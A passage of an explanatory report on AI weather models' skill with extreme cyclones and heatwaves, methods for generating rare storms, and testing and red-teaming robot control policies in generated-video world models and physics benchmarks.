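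For heat far beyond the old record, the AI ensembles' advantage grew to between 55 and 62 per cent, but only 28 such cases occurred and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In those cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18 per cent larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

### The test on 178 cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. GenCast and FourCastNet 3 forecast 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. Operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast 53 from 2025.

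The team scored how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual position, leaving out storms that too few members had predicted. In 2025, FGN scored higher than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78 per cent. In the earlier years, GenCast scored higher on 68 per cent of 106 storms, and FourCastNet 3 on 58 per cent. In 2025, the AI models also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately.

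FGN and GenCast still clearly underestimated the strongest winds in 2025, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the operational analysis. The AI ensembles' spread also did not match their errors well. But both closely reproduced the relationship between lower pressure and stronger wind, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the analysis.

The weak winds may be partly due to the training data, since ERA5 itself underestimates these winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learned from a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Models that learn from data can therefore avoid forecasting winds that are too weak.

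These findings are mostly consistent because the tests measure different things. A cyclone's track depends largely on the broad winds that carry it, which are not rare, so a model can predict where an unusually strong storm will go without predicting its strength. The 178 cyclones included every storm of at least Category 1, and the training data contain many like them. A local heat record may also resemble hotter weather elsewhere, so an AI model can predict it by translocation. Sun's team removed strong cyclones in all regions from the training data, and none of the later tests repeats that with an ensemble.

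The findings conflict mainly on whether AI models can forecast beyond local records. The newer ensembles are good evidence that they can for heat and cold, but the earlier warning still has support for wind. The cyclone experiment is the most direct evidence on events stronger than any similar one in the training data.

### Making a storm by gradient descent

Emergency planners need examples of storms that could happen but have not. Running a model many times with random changes rarely produces one. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) searches for them directly with NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. NeuralGCM can calculate how a small change to any starting value would affect the final forecast, so the search can work backwards from a chosen storm to starting values that could produce it.

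Their example starts from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in 2022. They wanted a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the US East Coast in 2012. They defined a penalty,

J = (z − g)² + αC + βR,

where z measures the pressure at a point off the mid-Atlantic coast after 48 hours, g is a very low target for it, C is the average squared change to the starting temperatures and R is the average squared change in the pressure pattern during the first hour. The constants α and β set the weight of the last two terms, which keep the starting state close to the real one and free of sudden jolts. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the starting state x in the direction that reduces J:

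new x = x − η∇J,

where ∇J is the list of sensitivities and η is the step size.

After 1,000 rounds, the simulated Fiona turned sharply west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa in Sandy. Most of the effect came from altering the weather around the hurricane, which changed how it merged with a trough of low pressure. Altering only the hurricane barely changed its path. The method produced similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes.

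The storm's depth depends partly on settings the user chooses. With α five times as large, the pressure fell only to about 940 hPa, and with no limit on changes to the starting state it fell to 896 hPa. The model's grid squares are also about 300 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The unaltered forecast ended with Fiona at 976 hPa, while the real storm was at about 930 to 935 hPa. The storm's turn to the west is therefore more believable than its exact pressure.

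### Sampling rare heatwaves with an AI guide

Gradient descent gives one storm and no probability. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, estimate probabilities by using a fast AI model to guide a slower physics-based one. They trained the AI model on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and looked for week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest:

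1. They start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July.
2. At set times, the AI model forecasts how hot the first week of August will be in each run.
3. The program copies the promising runs and stops many of the others.
4. PlaSim continues the surviving runs, with small differences between the copies.
5. The program adds up the weights of the runs that end in a heatwave.

The weights work as they do in importance sampling for driving tests. In the simplest case, if the program splits a run with a weight of 1/400 into four copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/1,600, so the extra heatwaves do not inflate the estimate.

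The team checked the method's return periods, the average times between heatwaves of a given strength, against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. With only 400 runs, the method gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, while 400 runs without guidance were accurate only up to about 50 years. An older form of guidance, based on the assumption that the hottest runs now will stay the hottest, produced almost no heatwaves with return periods beyond 100 years, and its results falsely implied an upper limit to the heat.

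When the team used the AI model alone for all 50,000 runs, it gave wrong return periods even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. It still worked as a guide because in that role it only has to rank the runs, while PlaSim calculates the weather. A poor ranking wastes computing time and makes the estimate noisier, but does not bias it. The method cannot be used to check whether PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones.

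### Checking a storm that never happened

Researchers can test a model that generates artificial storms by withholding real extreme storms from its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports such a test of StormGen, an AI model that generates rainfall. Researchers removed the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The model then generated many storms in the missing range, given only each storm's initial rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms. This result is more encouraging than FourCastNet's failure, though a new combination of duration and intensity may be easier to produce than a new maximum of either.

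Engineers can check a single storm's ingredients against observations. Hakim and Agrawal compared the air temperature in their trough, about 5.5 kilometres up, with balloon measurements since the 1960s. The air reached −22°C, while the record low for that date and hour was −21°C at one Virginia station and −20°C at another. The trough is therefore at or slightly beyond the observed extreme for the time of year. They also made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar average size, and none came close to the storm. This suggests that the storm is unlikely but doesn't establish its probability.

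They then started versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids from the altered state. With grid squares a quarter as wide, the storm still formed and reached 929 hPa. These versions share much of their design and training data, so an independent physics-based model that can represent a hurricane's core would be a stronger test. It should run from many slightly different versions of the altered state, because a storm that appears from only one exact starting state would be of little use to a planner. To support a claim that Fiona itself could have taken this path, the changes should also be no larger than the uncertainty in that day's measurements.

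## Robots tested and red-teamed in generated video

Checking a simulation against reality takes much more work in robotics than in weather forecasting. Engineers have to set up each scene, run the robot, record the result and reset the scene by hand. Some tests, such as having a robot reach for a knife beside someone's fingers, are too dangerous to run. Several research groups now run robots' control programs inside world models, as Waymo does with its cars, and have compared the results with real trials.

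### The test loop

A robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A test in a world model has five steps:

1. The engineer supplies a first image of the scene and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
2. The policy chooses its movements for the next second or so.
3. The world model generates the frames that the robot's cameras would record during those movements.
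4. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses its next movements. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the time runs out.
5. A judge watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images.

The share of successful runs is the predicted success rate.

Errors can build up because each generated frame affects the next. Suppose that each second of video has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, such as an object vanishing. An eight-second run then has a 92 per cent chance (0.99⁸) of avoiding such errors, and a one-minute run has a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰).

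The judge makes mistakes too. If it marks 5 per cent of successful runs as failures, a perfect policy will appear to fail 5 per cent of the time.

### Convincing pictures of wrong physics

Some of the properties that decide what happens are invisible in the first image. Two robot fingers that each press with a force F can hold an object of mass m if

2μF ≥ mg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity. With F at 10 newtons, the fingers can hold about 1 kilogram if μ is 0.5, but only 0.4 kilograms if a film of water reduces μ to 0.2. A 0.7-kilogram bottle would stay in the dry grip and slip out of the wet one, although the two might look the same on camera.

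In a physics-based simulator, the friction coefficient μ is a number an engineer can vary. A video model has no such setting and tends to show whatever usually followed similar images in its training data. The same problem arises when a carton may be full or empty, or a cable may be caught behind a box. Breakage is also difficult to predict because robots learn largely from demonstrations by people trying not to break anything, and these recordings contain few examples of it.

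In the videos generated for *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), the robot arm usually moves correctly, but an orange disappears in one video and an object changes into something else in another. The team suggests that the training videos contain far fewer frames of an arm touching objects than of an arm moving freely.

Soft objects and liquids are hard to model in physics-based simulators, and it can take months to make the simulated images look enough like those from a real camera.

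### Google DeepMind's Veo study

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues), a large comparison of robot trials in generated video with real trials. The researchers started with Veo 2, a general video generator, and trained it further on robot recordings. The resulting model takes a first image and a series of planned arm positions and generates matching video for four cameras at once.

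The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed tabletop robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or in another language. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

The world model ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

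The researchers then used an image editor to change the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the predicted rates were again too low.

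The videos also helped to explain some failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. The policies were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly.

For red-teaming, the team generated scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request. They kept only those in which both the picture and the instruction were needed to tell what was safe. In one generated run, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

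In both cases, the movement alone revealed the danger, so the model did not have to simulate an injury or a cracked screen. Engineers can avoid some of the weaknesses of generated physics by counting a dangerous action as a failure, whatever the video shows next.

The study gives examples of dangers that recurred on the real robot, but it does not give a recurrence rate or measure how many real dangers the search missed. The team reports that contact with small objects is still difficult to generate. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

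### Why a correct ranking is not enough

The Veo study measures agreement in two ways. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. It equals 1 whenever

predicted rate = a + b × real rate,

for any a and any positive b. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, looks for pairs of policies in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate among the pairs that the simulator reversed, and then averages these figures over all the policies. It is zero if the order is right.

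A simulator can get a perfect result on both measures and still predict badly wrong failure rates, as two imaginary simulators show.

| Policy | Real failure rate | Pessimistic simulator | Optimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| B | 5 per cent | 45 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| C | 1 per cent | 41 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Either simulator would help a developer choose C. But someone deciding whether C is safe enough to work beside people needs to know its failure rate, which the optimistic simulator underestimates by a factor of ten.

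Real trials can correct a constant error of this kind, but only for conditions like those in the trials. They also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a policy succeeded in all 80 of the Veo study's ordinary scenes, its failure rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the scenes were a random sample.

### WorldGym and unfamiliar actions

The Veo model's predictions were too low, which is usually the safer direction for an error. Quevedo and colleagues found that predictions can instead be too high when a robot's actions are out-of-distribution. They trained a world model, in a project later renamed WorldGym, on recordings from several kinds of robot and from LIBERO, a physics-based simulator. They then used it to predict how well a policy called OpenVLA would do in LIBERO, so the "true" success rates come from another simulator, not from real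 robots.

The training data included OpenVLA's own runs, so its normal actions were familiar. The team added random noise to create unfamiliar ones.

| Test | Success rate in LIBERO | Predicted by the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal actions, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Normal actions, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Normal actions, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Normal actions, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
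| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model preserved the order of the four task groups and of the three noise levels. But it did not preserve the order between normal and noisy actions. With normal actions, the policy's average success rate over the four groups was 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model. With a little noise, the rate fell to 0.09 in LIBERO but rose to 0.50 in the world model. That rise is within the margin of error, but the world model clearly failed to predict a fall of almost 0.6.

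The likely reason is that the world model continues an unfamiliar movement in a familiar way, so a gripper that should miss the object picks it up in the generated video. FourCastNet similarly forecast strong storms as closer to the range in its training data than they were. In the team's tests on recorded videos, the judge, GPT-4o, rarely labelled a failure as a success, so the judging probably explains little of the error.

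This bias is dangerous because a robot is most likely to move strangely when something unusual has happened or its policy has a fault. A robot tested in such a world model would score too low on routine work and too high when it was malfunctioning.

### WorldEval and a physics-based rival

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a world model with a physics-based simulator on the same tasks. It tested four policies on five tasks in more than 1,000 real trials. The world model receives the policy's internal representation of the action rather than the planned arm positions. This representation is a list of numbers that the policy network computes just before it outputs a movement.

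The team also had a physics-based simulation for three of the tasks. On those tasks, the average correlation with real success rates was 0.942 for the world model and 0.411 for the simulation. This is a large difference, but each correlation comes from only four policies. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the world model's correlation did so on two of the three tasks. Li and colleagues aimed to rank policies correctly, not to predict exact success rates.

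They also propose using the world model as a safety detector. In their example, a faulty policy made a real robot suddenly raise both arms, and the generated video broke up into a mosaic. This is more useful than a convincing video of success, but one example does not show how often it happens, and WorldGym's results suggest that engineers cannot rely on it.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

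A small number of real trials can correct the average error of a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running n trials both in reality and in simulation. Let Y be a trial's real score and f its simulated score. With N additional simulated trials, the simplest version of their estimate is

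(average of f over the N extra trials) + (average of Y − f over the n paired trials).

The second term estimates how far the simulator is off and in which direction.

In one experiment, a robot that had learned to pick up a tomato was scored from 0 to 1 on picking up other objects. In 60 paired trials, it averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. In 700 extra simulated trials, it averaged 0.174. The corrected estimate of its real-world average is 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

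The variance of this estimate is

σ²(f)/N + σ²(Y − f)/n,

compared with σ²(Y)/n for the real trials alone. In the experiment, σ²(Y) was 0.104 and σ²(Y − f) was 0.054. The standard error therefore falls from 0.042 to about 0.031. Even with unlimited simulation it would stay at 0.030, because more simulated trials do not shrink the second term.

The team's published confidence intervals use a refined version of the formula and require fewer assumptions. The interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, the reduction was about a fifth.

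The simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores has a smaller variance than the real scores alone. In an easier set of trials, π₀ had an average real score of 0.983, and the simulated scores barely correlated with the real ones. The variance of the difference was 0.029, about twice the 0.014 for the real scores, so the simulation gave no benefit.

This is a serious limit for safety testing, where the policies that matter most almost never fail. If a policy fails once in 1,000 trials, 60 paired trials have a 94 per cent chance of containing no failure, in which case they provide no evidence on whether the simulator predicts failures in the right situations.

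The paired trials must also be a random sample of the conditions the engineer wants to know about. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects but drew the objects for the extra simulated trials from a digital library, so any difference between the two collections would shift the estimate. They used a physics-based simulator, but the formula works for world models too. In WorldGym's test with slight noise, the average difference was 0.09 − 0.50 = −0.41, so the correction would have removed the error. An engineer who ran paired trials only with normal actions would have raised the prediction and made it worse.

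### Predictive red teaming

Another method predicts failures without generating any video. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edit a photograph of the scene and check how unfamiliar the result is to the policy:

1. An image editor changes one thing in ordinary photographs from the robot's cameras, such as the colour of the table. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
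2. The policy's network converts each edited image into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what it has detected.
3. A program finds the k most similar vectors from ordinary images and calculates the average of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two vectors. A large value means that the image is unfamiliar.
4. The program counts the images whose value exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is 1 minus their share of the total.

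The team sets the threshold so that the predicted success rate in ordinary conditions matches the measured one. Their policies succeeded in about 65 per cent of ordinary trials, so the threshold flags about 35 per cent of ordinary images. If it flags 90 of 100 edited images, the predicted success rate for the edited conditions is 10 per cent.

The researchers tested 12 changes in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. They changed the lighting and the table's colour and height, and added distracting objects or a person standing close by. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while the person made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter much more than the person.

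| | Policy with a motion planner | Policy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation over the 12 changes | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Each real success rate came from only about 20 trials, so its standard error is up to 0.11. Measurement noise could explain most of the error for the first policy, but probably not for the second.

The team then trained the first policy further on about an hour of extra demonstrations from each of the three conditions where it was predicted to do worst. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other lighting and table colours, for which the team had collected no new data. These gains are measured against the policy before the extra training, so some of the improvement may come from more varied data rather than from choosing the worst conditions.

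The method treats unfamiliarity as failure, so it will often err in the opposite direction from WorldGym. Engineers could combine the two by running a policy in a world model and distrusting any success that involves very unfamiliar images or actions.

But the method can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that looks the same but has a different mass. The image editor also changes the lighting without moving the shadows, and it edits each camera's view separately, so an added object's shape can differ from one view to another. People chose the 12 changes, so a hazard that nobody thought of would be missing here too.

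Automated search can widen the list. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang et al., 2025) describes a program that deforms simulated objects, within limits the user sets, until a trained policy fails badly. The program can find a shape that causes failure and that no one would have thought to try, but it changes only shapes.

### Comparing generated video with real experiments

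Researchers can also test a video model's physics without a robot. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, such as a falling row of dominoes. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles. A model receives the start of an experiment, as one image or a short clip, and generates the next five seconds.

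A program then compares the generated video with the real one, measuring where, when and how much things move and how closely the pixels match. Two real runs of the same experiment also differ slightly, so the score is relative to how closely those runs match each other. If the areas of movement overlap by 60 per cent between two real videos, and by 30 per cent between the generated video and a real one, the model scores 0.5 on that measure.

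VideoPoet scored highest on the original leaderboard of the *Physics IQ Benchmark*, with 29.5 per cent. The models did better on fluids than on solids, and video that looked realistic did not necessarily show correct physics.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues reviewed the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* (June 2026) and judged the text descriptions unclear for 69 of the 198 test videos. In 59 videos, the program had counted movements that were not part of the experiment. The team corrected both problems, changed the scoring so that every video counts equally, and tested six newer models.

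| Model | Rank on the original test | Rank on the corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| P-Video | 4 | 6 |
| Cosmos 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Sora 2 | 6 | 5 |

Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order in the ranking. An engineer choosing a simulator by the original ranking would have picked Wan 2.2, whose lead came partly from the irrelevant movements. The corrected test still compares each video with only one real outcome, so it can penalise other physically possible outcomes. It also does not check whether energy and momentum are conserved.

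Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A company can change an online model without renaming it, so engineers who use such a model as a simulator need to repeat their validation regularly.

Another benchmark, WorldReasonBench from Tsinghua University, tests whether a model continues a scene sensibly, for example when an apple drops from a branch. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, current generators produce impressive images, but their understanding of the world is not as good.

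These tests can rule out a poor video model, but passing them does not show that a model is accurate enough for testing robots. A model that generates falling dominoes correctly may still show a gripper holding a wet bottle that would slip in reality.

### When simulated and real tests differ

Simulated and real success rates are hard to compare when they come from different tests. In a hypothetical example, a simulated humanoid robot succeeds in 60 of 100 runs across ten tasks, while a real humanoid running a different policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time at packing parts in a factory.

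The policies and tasks differ between the two tests, so the difference of 35 percentage points does not mean that the simulation is harder than reality. The simulated test covers a wider range of work, while the factory trial includes the real weight, friction and contact that a simulator has to approximate. Measuring the simulator's accuracy would require running the same policy on the same ten tasks with a matching real robot.

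The factory result is direct evidence about packing those parts, but a success rate does not measure how serious the failures are. If each part counts as one attempt, a robot that handles 1,000 parts will fail with about 50 of them. Hitting a worker once would matter far more than dropping 50 parts into a bin, so a safety test has to count serious failures separately.
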